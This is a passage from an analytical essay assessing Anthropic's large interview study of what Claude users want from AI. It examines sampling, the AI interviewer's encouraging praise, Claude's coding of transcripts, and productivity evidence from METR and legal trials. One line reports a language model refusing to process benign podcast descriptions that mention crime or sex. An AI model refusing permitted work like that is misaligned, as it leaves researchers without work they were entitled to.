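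They were unrepresentative of workers as a whole. About 30% had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US employees, and 23% were managers, compared with 7%. Only 12% were women. Few were drivers, builders or kitchen staff.

Most of the survey was about AI's effects on respondents' jobs, but the last question asked them to "dream big" and describe the economy they hoped AI would have shaped in ten years. They answered in their own words, and a classifier tagged each answer with every theme that applied.

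Over half hoped for some form of augmentation. They wanted to work with AI on things that felt meaningful, to have careers that still mattered, or to see new industries and jobs. Just over half hoped AI would automate the tedious parts of their work, leaving more free time and more room for meaning outside work. About a third hoped the economic gains would be widely shared.

More than half of people named each of the two leading themes, so some must have named both. A person can want both an interesting job and short hours. The single-label ranking of December 2025 could not show this overlap. When people could be counted under both themes, better work and a better life were almost equally common.

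People also mentioned free time without being asked what the automation was for, which supports the better-life reading and counts against the idea that the interviewer prompted it. But the question was about a whole economy ten years away, and what people hope for society may differ from what they want from AI day to day. The theme also combines getting rid of tedious tasks with having more time off, so some people in it may have cared about only one of these.

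### What people used Claude for

One might expect actual use to settle the question, and Anthropic has published figures for several periods. The share for work is what remains after subtracting personal use and coursework:

| Claude.ai conversations | November 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Work | about 46% | about 46% |
| Personal | 35% | 42% |
| Coursework | 19% | 12% |

Anthropic (2026) took the later figures from a week in early February. It attributes the changes partly to students being on holiday and partly to the arrival of new, more casual users. People who had signed up a year earlier used Claude for personal matters in 38% of their conversations, compared with 44% for the newest users. If casual users keep arriving, repeating the interviews might well turn up fewer people who mainly want professional excellence.

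In the spring of 2026, personal use of Claude rose from around 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, according to Anthropic's combined data on ordinary chats and those in Cowork, its tool for handing longer tasks to Claude. At weekends, people asked less often for business letters and slide decks and more often for emotional support, medical information and investment advice. Conversations about starting a business were also most common on Saturdays and Sundays. Many people seem to pursue entrepreneurship in their free time, which is one more reason it is hard to place on either side of the table.

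Work was the largest use of Claude in November 2025, just before the interviews, but that can't be the whole reason professional excellence came first. About 46% of conversations were for work, but only 27.5% of respondents mainly wanted professional excellence or entrepreneurship. The first figure is a share of conversations and the second is a share of people, so the difference is only suggestive. Still, many people who used Claude at work seem to have hoped for something else from it.

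A conversation about work also doesn't show what the person wanted from it. The software engineer in Mexico who could now leave on time would have appeared in these figures as someone using Claude for work, and so would a colleague who spent the saved hour on a harder problem.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. Of these users, 84.4% said they used AI most often for productivity. Those who gave it up for fourteen days met more people in person, spent more time socialising and felt less lonely than the others. The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after they had gone back to using AI. The increase in socialising is some evidence that AI had not been giving these people more time for friends and family.

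This doesn't show that people were wrong about what they wanted, since the participants could have hoped for more time with others and found that AI was a poor way to get it. Their comments suggest one reason: without AI, they asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to the chatbot, so some of the extra company came from chores that AI is supposed to take away.

Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (December 2026), a study of about 2,000 Claude users, also gives little reason to think that more use by itself means a better life. People's wellbeing tended to be more closely linked to how they approached AI than to how much they used Claude.

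## How far the ranking can be trusted

Both readings of the study assume that professional excellence really was the most common want. Sceptics doubt that we can infer much about people in general from the ranking, because of who took part, who interviewed them, how the questions were ordered and how Claude sorted the answers. Anthropic accepts part of this criticism. Some of the problems are more serious than others, and some may have made professional excellence look less popular than it was.

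### Volunteers who already used Claude

Every respondent was a Claude user who had volunteered for the interview, so the study left out people who had never tried AI or had tried it and given up. Anthropic acknowledges this, describing the respondents as "active Claude users who'd already found enough value to keep using AI". In the follow-up on economics, Anthropic adds that active users who are willing to take a survey may be more likely than the average user to report productivity gains. Hybrid Horizons, which is otherwise enthusiastic about the study, says it is not "a referendum on public opinion".

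The Decoder's *Claude survey*, a news article about the economics follow-up, mainly criticizes the sample for including nobody who used Claude only through an employer's account. It calls the sample "far from representative" and argues that people who use AI on their own initiative are more likely to report new abilities than people whose employers gave them the tool to get existing work done faster.

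The same gap may well have reduced professional excellence's lead in the ranking of wants. The employees it left out, who have Claude for their job, presumably think of AI mostly in connection with that job, and few of them would turn to a company account for companionship or help with a business of their own.

Programmers, on the other hand, may have raised the figure. According to Anthropic (2026), tasks from computing and mathematical occupations made up 35% of conversations on Claude.ai in February 2026. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether programmers want professional excellence more than other people do. But suppose, for illustration, that 25% of them want it most, against 16% of everyone else. Changing only the share of programmers in the sample from 4%, as among US employees, to 30%, as in Anthropic's survey of spring 2026, would then raise the figure for professional excellence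 by 2.3 points, from 16.4% to 18.7%.

The roughly 32,000 interviews that Anthropic discarded probably matter less. Even if all those people had given serious answers, personal transformation would have tied with professional excellence overall only if it had led by nearly 13 percentage points among them.

### The company's own interviewer

Anthropic built the interviewer, wrote the questions, analysed the answers and sells the product the respondents were using. In *anthropic research subject #80,508*, the interviewer opens by telling the developer that it wants to understand people's experiences with "LLM-based AI tools like Claude". (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.) An introduction like this may have led people to think of what Claude already does, much of which is office work, before they heard the question about the magic wand.

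People who distrust AI companies were presumably less likely to accept the invitation. Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025 for its Anthropic Public Record series, and only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how to develop and use AI. No other institution in the survey scored lower. People who used AI every day, both at work and in private, trusted AI companies more than the public did.

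The interviewer also tended to be encouraging. When the visual-effects artist in *Interview with Claude* described the assistant they wanted, Claude replied "That's a compelling vision." Researchers usually train human interviewers not to praise answers, because people learn from praise what the interviewer likes to hear. The artist had already named a want, so the praise could affect only their later answers. Praise would distort the ranking only if Claude praised some wants more than others, and there are too few public transcripts to tell whether it did.

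Anthropic's best reply is that it noticed people speaking candidly in the interviews about subjects its human researchers rarely hear about, such as grief, money trouble and failed relationships. In the earlier trial with 1,250 professionals, about 97% felt the conversation had captured their thoughts accurately. That is encouraging, but those participants were paid, and people can feel well understood by an interviewer who has steered them.

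A commenter on the Hybrid Horizons essay doubted that the AI interviewer was what made people candid. The commenter had run large surveys inside products and received "intensely personal responses" to simple open questions, without any conversation. They thought people open up when they care about a product and believe their feedback will shape it. Anthropic could test this by giving some users the interviewer and others an empty text box.

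The sponsor, Anthropic, also controls the evidence. Outsiders can reanalyse the trial, but for the public study they have only percentages and selected quotes. Anthropic has since taken two steps towards openness, but neither covers the interviews of December 2025. Its terms for interviews completed after 23 March 2026 let it share interview data with selected outside researchers and journalists. Later in 2026, it let groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, choose their own questions and study summaries of how people use Claude. It published the summary data from each project.

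### Hopes before fears

Anthropic acknowledges that asking about hopes before fears may have led respondents to dwell on the positive, and that respondents may have put less effort into the later questions. Consistent with this, about 7,600 fewer people gave a substantive answer about their worries than about their wants.

Anthropic replies that the order can't explain everything. It found that people who valued a benefit of AI often feared a related harm too. Across five such pairs, the benefit and harm occurred together 1.6 to 3.0 times as often as chance would predict. Anthropic argues that these ratios should have been roughly equal if the structure of the interview had produced the pattern.

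This is a reasonable defence of the finding that hopes and fears go together, but it has little bearing on the ranking of wants. The ranking is less vulnerable on this point because people said what they wanted before the interviewer brought up any dangers. Asking about dangers first might still have produced a different result, since someone who has just spent five minutes on job losses may be less eager to hand their routine tasks to AI.

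The warm-up question could be a bigger problem, because it may have kept respondents' minds on work when they answered the next one. It asked what they had last used a chatbot for, and since nearly half of Claude.ai conversations were for work, many must have started by describing a work task. The published transcripts don't settle whether this affected their answers. The developer stayed with work, but the artist went from describing a broken wifi connection to wanting a personal assistant.

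### Claude as the coder

Anthropic calls its classifiers "hand-validated", but neither the main report nor the appendix passages that benn quotes show how often Claude and human coders agreed.

An earlier Anthropic study of emotional conversations with Claude, published in June 2025, gives a rough idea of how often Claude's labels match those of human raters. Claude and the raters agreed in 93.9% of cases on whether a conversation was about creating content, in 89.8% on whether Claude had pushed back against the user, and in 84.3% on the type of emotional conversation. Choosing one of nine overlapping wants is probably harder than any of these tasks, so agreement may have been lower in the interview study.

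When Pew Research Center (2024) used a language model to sort information from podcast descriptions, the model sometimes confused people with similar names or took hosts for guests, as human coders also might. It also refused to process some descriptions that mentioned crime or sex, even in general terms. Pew found the tool extremely helpful but warned that researchers can't "just turn [it] loose" and expect good results. Models have improved a great deal since then. Refusals can't have been common in Anthropic's study, because many respondents talked about war, illness and death, yet only 1% ended up without a stated want.

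A less obvious risk is that Claude both interviewed people and interpreted the transcripts. If it reads a person a certain way during the interview, it may well read them the same way afterwards, partly because the transcripts contain its own summaries of what people meant, such as its suggestion that the artist wanted more "mental bandwidth". The resulting errors would not necessarily cancel out.

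One safeguard is to code a few hundred interviews by hand, develop the categories from those, and then have a model code the rest. Anthropic instead had an algorithm group the answers first. This reduced the influence of the researchers' expectations on the groups, but it makes a published comparison with human coders more important.

### How much error would change the order

Sampling error is the smallest problem with the ranking. In a random sample of 80,508 people, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 0.3 percentage points on professional excellence's 18.8% share, and about 0.4 points on its 5.1-point lead over personal transformation. Anthropic didn't pick people at random, so these margins show only that chance is not a plausible explanation for first place.

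Coding errors could matter much more. Suppose Claude put some people under professional excellence who belonged under personal transformation. Correcting one such label moves a person from the first group to the second and narrows the gap between them by two. The gap is about 4,100 people, so about 2,050 corrections would close it, or 13.6% of the professional excellence group. The table gives the same calculation for the other close categories.

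| Want | Points behind professional excellence | Share of the professional excellence group that would have to move for a tie | People (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal transformation | 5.1 | 13.6% | 2,050 |
| Life management | 5.3 | 14.1% | 2,130 |
| Time freedom | 7.7 | 20.5% | 3,100 |
| Financial independence | 9.1 | 24.2% | 3,660 |
| Entrepreneurship | 10.1 | 26.9% | 4,070 |
| Learning and growth | 10.4 | 27.7% | 4,190 |

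In the 2025 study, Claude and the human raters disagreed in 6.1% to 15.7% of cases, so an error rate of one in seven is realistic, though towards the high end. But a tie would also require nearly all the errors to go from professional excellence to the same other want, with few going back. This is unlikely for personal transformation, which has little in common with professional excellence. It is more plausible for life management, because a wish for a clear head can be about work or home.

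The ranking holds up well if the errors are spread evenly. Suppose 15% of all labels are wrong and the mislabeled people really belong, in equal numbers, among the other eight wants. Professional excellence would then fall to about 17.5% and personal transformation to about 13.2%, so the lead would shrink only from 5.1 points to 4.2.

Professional excellence's first place is fairly safe if one accepts Anthropic's nine categories and its rule of one want per person. The order of second and third place is less certain, because the gap of about 160 people between personal transformation and life management is within the sampling error, and about 80 wrong labels would be enough to close it. Some interviews also may not have a single right label. Two careful human readers could easily disagree about people like the software engineer who wanted both a career and time with loved ones.

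### Is it the largest qualitative study?

Anthropic's claim is plausible by number of people, since its 80,508 is larger than the totals reported for two other projects. The Next Web puts the Shoah Foundation's archive at between 52,000 and 59,000 testimonies about genocide, in 40 languages. It also says the World Bank's "Voices of the Poor" synthesized the experiences of over 60,000 people in 60 countries, but benn describes interviews in 23 countries, so the World Bank's total may not come from a single set of interviews.

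The Next Web adds that the earlier projects differed from Anthropic's in depth and stakes. Anthropic's interviews total between 13,000 and 20,000 hours of conversation, but each lasted only 10 to 15 minutes, so no respondent had long to explain themselves. The World Bank's researchers lived and worked among the people they were asking about. They worked 14 to 15 hours a day, often wrote up their notes until dawn, and filled close to 10,000 pages.

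benn thinks that effort was part of the result. The researchers in Uzbekistan wrote that their most important finding was the sympathy they had gained for their own people, and benn doubts that anyone learns this way when one machine holds the conversations and another summarises them. Anthropic's team would partly disagree, since its members most often remarked on how moving it was to read about how Claude had affected people's lives. But they can have read only a small share of the interviews closely, and someone who reads many transcripts in full may notice when a category doesn't fit.

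The study's large size also adds little to the ranking's reliability, because it doesn't correct for who volunteered. A random sample of 5,000 Claude users would have had a margin of error of about 1.1 points, small enough to easily separate professional excellence from the runner-up. Interviewing 16 times as many people mainly helps with studying small groups, such as the respondents in Central Asia, and with finding rare experiences.

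### Claude users and everyone else

The Public Record survey is a useful comparison because the same company ran it at about the same time with people who mostly weren't heavy users of AI. Respondents chose their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17. Curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's came first at 48%, followed by helping people with disabilities at 36%. Technological progress and making life easier in general each got 23%. Therapy and reducing loneliness were among the least popular options.

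None of the public's four leading hopes is about doing one's own job better. The kind of hope that ranked first with the public falls under societal transformation, which only 9.4% of Claude users wanted most. Personal transformation ranked second among Claude users, but the public showed little interest in therapy or companionship from AI.

Much of this contrast probably comes from differences in the questions. Anthropic asked Claude users what AI could help them with in their own lives, and asked the public about their hopes for AI in general. Someone who hopes AI will cure cancer could still answer the first question by asking for help with email. The public also chose from a list, which may have reminded people of diseases they wouldn't have brought up themselves.

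The survey's questions about work give stronger evidence against the ranking. Anthropic asked people how much AI involvement they wanted in 14 kinds of task in their own job, and for most of the tasks a majority wanted none. Three-quarters thought AI was at least as good as humans at research, yet nearly half wanted no AI even in the tasks they thought it did best, such as research and data analysis. Professional excellence starts with handing tasks to AI, so it can hardly be the main hope of people who want AI kept out of their work.

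The result seems to conflict with the survey by Shao, Zope and colleagues, in which US workers were fairly willing to hand over nearly half of the tasks. But those workers rated specific tasks they knew, many of them dull, while the Public Record used broad headings such as "research". A person may want to keep research and still be glad to hand over the formatting of references.

The Public Record also has a sampling problem, though a milder one. It surveyed people who had signed up for an online panel run by the polling company YouGov, and weighted the results to match the US population. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) excluded polls from panels that anyone can join, because they can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% when Pew asked the same question of a panel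 it had recruited at random.

Roser compared five surveys with random samples, and in all five more Americans were negative than positive about AI. In Pew's survey of June 2026, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. The exact figures depend on the wording, since many people choose a middle answer when one is offered (37% did in Pew's survey). Quinnipiac University found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good and 34% expected more good than harm.

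Among the people Anthropic interviewed, 67% were positive about AI overall, and no country fell below 60%. Even the Quinnipiac figure is far lower. The method may explain part of the difference, because Claude judged people's attitudes from interviews that began by asking about their hopes. But a gap this wide suggests that Claude users do think differently about AI.

People can have a bad opinion of AI and still want its help with paperwork. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, found that 60% of US adults were uncomfortable with AI for tasks like diagnosis and treatment, twice the share who were comfortable. They were more open to AI doing administrative work, preferably with a person checking it. This is similar to professional excellence, where the professional hands routine work to AI but keeps the decisions that need judgement, although the respondents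 were answering mostly as patients.

Whether the public will come to want what Claude users want depends partly on why the two groups differ. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports on a survey by Gallup and Microsoft in 37 countries, in which people who used AI more often generally trusted it more and felt better about it. Pablo Diego-Rosell, a senior scientist at Gallup, told Gault that the survey can't show whether experience makes people comfortable with AI or whether people who already trust it are more willing to use it.

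Anthropic suggests that the heaviest users may show where mainstream opinion is heading. In late 2025, about 6% of Americans used AI every day for both work and private life. They were more likely than other Americans to be young, male, urban, employed and college-educated, and nearly two-thirds called themselves early adopters of technology, compared with 30% of the public. If experience with AI changes what people want from it, other people could come to want what Claude users want now. But this group is so unusual that it is at least as likely that its members were enthusiastic about AI before they began using it heavily.

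Users of other chatbots may resemble Claude users more than the general public does. Most of the ChatGPT users in the experiment by Zhao, Wang and colleagues used AI mainly for productivity, though they may have hoped for something else from it.

What Claude users want is a good guide for a company deciding how to improve Claude, but a poor one for a government that has to consider people who avoid AI or lose work to it. *Who is the public?* (Dai, 2026) reports on a workshop at the University of California, Berkeley, about how the public could give feedback on AI. Dai argues that data about users are essential if AI affects society largely through them, but also calls "ChatGPT users" a very particular way to define the public, and the same is true of Claude users.

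Dai also advises against trusting more than one significant figure in a poll. Rounded that way, professional excellence is at 20%, and personal transformation, life management, time freedom and financial independence tie for second at 10%.

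## Whether AI already delivers what users want

Most of the people Anthropic interviewed thought they were already getting at least a little of what they wanted. When the interviewer asked the delivery question, 81% said that AI had taken a step towards their want. Anthropic sorted their examples into six kinds of help, with a seventh category for people whom AI had not helped:

| What AI had done | Share | People (approximate) |
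|---|---|---|
| Productivity: sped up work or automated repetitive tasks | 32.0% | 25,800 |
| Had not delivered | 18.9% | 15,200 |
| Cognitive partnership: helped someone think through ideas and problems | 17.2% | 13,800 |
| Learning: taught a skill or subject | 9.9% | 8,000 |
| Technical accessibility: made it possible to build something once out of reach | 8.7% | 7,000 |
| Research synthesis: made sense of a large amount of information | 7.2% | 5,800 |
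| Emotional support: offered comfort, advice or company | 6.1% | 4,900 |

The productivity category covers only the routine tasks that people got rid of. The other half of professional excellence, using the freed time to do better work, has no category because the labels describe what AI did, not the results. Anthropic's example for productivity is a software engineer in Japan who saw AI do a business task better than a human for the first time. The engineer left work on time that day and picked up their daughter from daycare, which sounds more like time freedom.

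More people named productivity as something AI had delivered (32.0%) than mainly wanted professional excellence or entrepreneurship (27.5%), so at least 3,600 people who got faster work mainly wanted something else.

Technical accessibility covers cases where AI lets people do things they otherwise couldn't. Someone in South Korea built a video editor for people with hearing disabilities in three weeks, and described the work as "completely outside my field". An office worker in Ukraine who is mute built a text-to-speech bot with Claude and can now talk with friends in almost real time. These stories are among the most impressive in the study, but few involve people getting better at a profession they already had.

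### How small a step can be

The delivery question sets a low standard, since it asked only about a step toward what the user wanted. A healthcare worker in the United States was living in a homeless shelter and hoped to sort out their finances and get a house. AI had helped them think of ways to present their digital marketing business, and they could now see a path they had not considered before. Anthropic fairly presents this as an example of AI delivering, even though the worker still had no house.

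Similarly, the visual-effects artist wanted an assistant that acts without being asked, but the step they described was Claude Code finding a file on request.

In the public transcripts, the interviewer asked for an example instead of a yes or no. This may have raised the figure further, since people find it easier to give an example than to tell a polite interviewer that they don't have one.

On the other hand, AI had not really failed everyone in the 18.9%. Anthropic's definition includes people who weren't using AI for what they wanted and people who wanted things it cannot do yet. One person in Germany wanted AI to clean the windows and empty the dishwasher, which a chatbot cannot do, so that they could paint and write poetry. They complained that the arrangement was currently "exactly the other way around".

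The 81% is therefore best read as the share of users who could name at least one relevant good experience. It doesn't measure how satisfied they were or how much of what they wanted AI had yet to deliver.

Anthropic's main report doesn't break down the delivery results by what people wanted, so it has no figure for professional excellence. About 15,200 people overall said AI had not delivered, slightly more than the whole professional excellence group, so that group's success rate could in principle be anything from zero to 100%. It was probably above average, because in 2025 AI already handled much routine writing and coding but did no housework, though this is a guess. Anthropic labeled every interview for both what the person wanted and whether AI had delivered, so it could publish the breakdown.

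### Time saved and time lost

Of the benefits and harms that Claude looked for in the interviews, four bear directly on whether AI can take over routine work:

| Mentioned in the interview | All mentions | From experience | Only expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time saved | 50% | 37% | 13% |
| Illusory productivity | 18% | 17% | 1% |
| Better decisions | 22% | 19% | 3% |
| Unreliability | 37% | 29% | 8% |

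Anthropic uses the term "illusory productivity" for time savings that disappear. Almost everyone who mentioned the problem had experienced it rather than just worried about it. Still, more than twice as many people had saved time with AI as had found the savings illusory.

The label combines two different complaints. Some people spent so long checking and correcting AI's work that they saved no time. Others saved time but had more to do, because people now expected more of them. A freelance software engineer in France said the ratio of work to rest "hasn't changed at all" and that one has to run faster and faster to stay in place. Better models should help with the first complaint, since accurate work needs less correcting, but they may well make the second worse.

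Self-employed people were the most likely to mention both time saved and time lost. According to Anthropic, this is because they have no employer to protect them from the new pace of work, so they feel the gains and the pressure directly.

Unreliability is the more serious obstacle to professional excellence. It was the only harm mentioned by more people than the benefit Anthropic paired with it, and most of those who mentioned it had experienced it. It was also the most common worry when the interviewer asked about dangers, at 26.7%. Counting remarks from anywhere in the conversation, 37% of people mentioned it.

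Some of the errors were merely annoying, as when an employee in Brazil had to take photographs to convince the AI that it was wrong. A researcher in the United States described a worse problem, a "large, slow hallucination" in which the answers were consistent, confident and wrong in small ways that added up. (A hallucination is a false statement that an AI presents as fact.) Users can't tell which answers contain errors like these without checking every one. Another American called this a permanent "fact-check tax" on attention, which people who want professional excellence hope AI will free up.

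### Productivity on a scale from 1 to 7

Maxim Massenkoff and Saffron Huang published Anthropic's follow-up on economics on 22 April 2026. It measured changes in people's productivity using Claude's ratings from 1 to 7, where 1 meant less productive, 2 meant no change, and higher numbers meant larger gains. One person rated 7 had made a website in four or five days that would once have taken months.

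The average was 5.1, which Anthropic describes as "substantially more productive". About 55% of respondents described a gain, 3% reported no change or a loss, and 42% gave no clear indication.

The average looks more impressive than it is, for two reasons. The scale has five levels for gains and only one for losses, so even its midpoint of 4 is an improvement. The average also presumably covers only the 58% of people whom Claude could rate. If the other 42% had experienced no change, the average for the whole group would be about 3.8, a smaller gain. That assumption is pessimistic, since many of them may have talked about something else, such as their health or their children's schooling.

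Anthropic found that, among people who explicitly mentioned effects on productivity, 48% described a scope gain, meaning that they could do new kinds of task, and 40% described a speed gain. Some mentioned better quality, often from more thorough checks of code, contracts and other paperwork. A few mentioned cost, including one person who couldn't afford a social media manager.

Anthropic's example of a speed gain is an accountant who built a software tool that cut a two-hour financing task to 15 minutes. If the task comes up once a week, the tool saves about 90 hours a year. But few accountants could build software before AI, so the same story could have served as an example of scope. The published quote also ends before the accountant explains how they used the saved time, which determines whether the gain counts as professional excellence.

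Even if every user's claim is true, the typical scope gain is a poor match for professional excellence, because taking up a second trade is different from mastering the first. Anthropic's example is a self-described "non tech guy" who is now a "full stack developer", someone who builds both the visible part of a website and the systems behind it. The Decoder advises some scepticism about that job title and notes that Anthropic did not measure how well people's projects turned out.

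### Who gained the most

People in the best-paid and worst-paid occupations reported the largest gains. The result for the best-paid holds even without computing and mathematical jobs. It also fits an earlier finding from Anthropic's usage data that Claude shortens tasks by a larger percentage when they require more education.

Among the major occupational groups, managers came first and computing and mathematical workers second. Scientists and lawyers had the mildest gains.

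The occupation labels don't always match the work people were describing, though. Most of the "managers" were entrepreneurs using Claude to build a business, and some of the low-paid workers were talking about side projects. The delivery driver's rating would reflect progress on an online shop rather than faster deliveries. Computing workers therefore provide the best evidence of large gains within an existing profession, and researchers have measured their productivity more carefully than that of any other group.

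### When Anthropic asked directly

Massenkoff and Huang wrote that structured surveys should confirm their results. In its Economic Index Survey, launched the same month, Anthropic asked about productivity directly. Most respondents reported gains in speed (86%), scope (82%) and quality (69%), and Anthropic found that 27% had saved money on services they would otherwise have bought.

These shares are far higher than those from the interviews, and speed now comes slightly ahead of scope. Much of the difference probably comes from the method. Few people list every benefit of a tool without being asked, but most will agree to several when a survey names them. Anthropic also left infrequent users out of the survey sample, and its models had improved since the interviews. The order of scope and speed therefore doesn't mean much, and most regular users believe they have gained both.

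The quality figure is the most interesting of the three for professional excellence, since working faster could just mean producing more of the same. But people rated their own work, and nobody checked it.

### Developers who felt faster

The best-known reason to distrust such opinions comes from METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a study of 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. When AI was allowed, most of the programmers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

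Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they thought it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks had taken 19% longer with AI. Interviews cannot detect this form of illusory productivity.

The slowdown itself is now history, since it concerns tools from the first half of 2025. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who together worked on more than 800 tasks:

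| Programmers | Tools | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | Early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 of the original 16 | Late 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new recruits | Late 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later intervals include zero, so the trial doesn't prove a speedup. METR thinks there was one, and that it was probably larger than the table suggests, because programmers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed were holding back tasks that they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it, and such tasks would have shown the largest gains. Lower pay ($50 an hour instead of $150) also discouraged people from taking part.

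Some programmers also couldn't say how long a task had taken them, because they ran several AI agents at once or did something else while an agent worked. METR calls its data "very weak evidence" for the size of the improvement.

Time savings can also be estimated from records of what people did. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimates that the tasks seven METR technical staff did with Claude Code in January 2026 would have taken between 1.5 and 13 times as long without it. METR treats this as a soft upper limit on the real benefit, since doing some tasks ten times faster doesn't mean people create ten times as much value.

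### Faster work and more valuable work

The distinction between speed and value matters for professional excellence. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, and asked about each separately. One of the value questions was how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as what they had delivered in the past month.

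The median worker said AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked about value, the median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how it worded the question.

METR had expected a gap, because AI changes which tasks people choose. For example, a researcher can now build an interactive dashboard for their data much faster than they could without AI, but the project may not have needed one. Some of these workers seem to have moved to tasks that AI makes quick, which may be quite different from the work that people who want professional excellence have in mind.

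Even the value figures may be too high. METR's staff, who know about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more of the value questions. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so the sample probably leans towards those with strong views on AI.

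The workers' memories are also hard to reconcile with the trial. They recalled a value gain of about 1.3 times in March 2025, in the middle of the period when the trial's 16 programmers were working more slowly with AI. The results could both be right, since these were different people doing different work. But nothing in the survey shows that self-reports have become reliable.

People are probably now right that AI helps them, though how much remains uncertain. The median worker said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI for that month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because it had Claude estimate the salaries and partly because employers receive much of the value. The response at least suggests that people believe what they say about AI's usefulness.

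### Lawyers as a test case

Lawyers gave the most contradictory answers in the interviews. Nearly half had run into AI's unreliability themselves, compared with 29% of all respondents. They were also more likely than people in any other occupation to report better decision-making, but the legal professions had some of the smallest productivity gains.

These results can all be true. A lawyer who asks Claude what is wrong with an argument may learn about a weakness they had missed, and they can judge that criticism even if Claude gets other things wrong. This improves the decision without saving time. Drafting a document with AI should be faster, but the lawyer is responsible for every citation and has to look each one up. Lawyers may also notice more errors than other people because finding mistakes in documents is a large part of their job.

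The checking is still necessary. Dahl and colleagues tested public chatbots in 2024 on questions about US federal court cases and found hallucination rates from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) acknowledges that models have improved enormously since then, but adds that prominent law firms were still filing court documents with hallucinations in April 2026. These firms presumably had good tools and plenty of staff to check the results.

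Controlled trials have found larger gains than the lawyers in the interviews reported. Schwarcz and colleagues had law students do six legal tasks with one of two AI tools or with none. According to AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026), productivity rose by 38% to 140% on five of the tasks. One tool looked up legal sources before answering, and its users' work contained about as many hallucinations as work done without AI. The other, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, made the analysis deeper but introduced new hallucinations. A trial with students on set tasks does not justify AI World's conclusion that the productivity question is "empirically settled", especially when practising lawyers reported modest gains.

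A trial from July 2026 comes closer to real legal work. When someone sued over a debt never responds, the creditor can ask the court for a default judgment, a win without a contest. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles, staff attorneys have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted the creditor's request. In 4% of them, a major defect should have prevented the judgment. In 10%, the creditor should have received less money, and 32% contained errors that needed correcting before judgment.

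The researchers worked with the court's judges and attorneys to build an assistant that reads the files, about 55 pages per case, and recommends whether to find each requirement met. It highlights the passages behind every recommendation so a person can check them and decide. In the trial, 66 law students reviewed cases with or without the assistant. Those who had it were, on average, 25.9% faster and 6.0% more accurate per requirement. It helped most where they would otherwise have had to search through many documents, cutting errors by up to 62% and time by up to 34%.

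This is very close to what professional excellence means. AI does the tedious search, the lawyer still makes the judgements, and the work is quicker and better. Worledge and colleagues believe theirs may be the first study of a legal task to find meaningful gains in both speed and quality. The participants were students with more time than court staff have, so the effect on working attorneys could be larger or smaller, though the researchers consider their set-up conservative.

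The highlighting may largely explain why it worked. In an earlier experiment by Nielsen and colleagues with 206 law students, AI that highlighted passages in legal complaints cut the time students took by 30% with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries improved neither speed nor quality. A highlight leads the reader to the original words, while a careful reader has to check a summary against the whole document. Some of the lawyers' disappointment may therefore have come from using a general chatbot for work that needs a tool with sources attached.

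### What current models can do

The respondents described AI as it was in December 2025 or earlier, and it has changed a great deal since. Much of the research on AI and productivity is even older. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) lists the main trials, which found gains of 14% to 15% for customer-support staff and 26% for programmers in field experiments. All of these trials tested AI that completes code or answers questions, rather than AI agents, which carry out a whole task by themselves.

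Evidence of AI's failures can also go out of date. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) recounts a study in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a task that was beyond GPT-4. Those who used the model were 19% less likely to get the right answer. Trusting AI on a task it can't do is still dangerous, but there are now far fewer such tasks.

METR measures this progress by a model's time horizon. This is the length of software task that the model completes half the time, where length means how long the task would take a skilled person. In a blog post on AI and programmers, Dubach gives a horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models in the 2025 trial, and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. The later figure is about 12 hours, or a day and a half of office work, and Anthropic has released stronger models since.

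A 50% success rate is too low to hand over work without checking it, and METR's tasks are tidier than those in a real company. But in August 2026, Anthropic published early results from a METR study of actual Claude Code sessions, in which newer models saved users significantly more time than older ones. Claude estimated how long the work would have taken by hand. METR compared such estimates with known times from an earlier study of programmers and found them correlated.

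For most professionals, who don't write software, the clearest recent evidence is what they have Claude produce. In the spring of 2026, work conversations most often produced documents and reports (20%), explanations (9%) and email drafts (7%). Much of this is the routine paperwork that interviewees wanted to be rid of.

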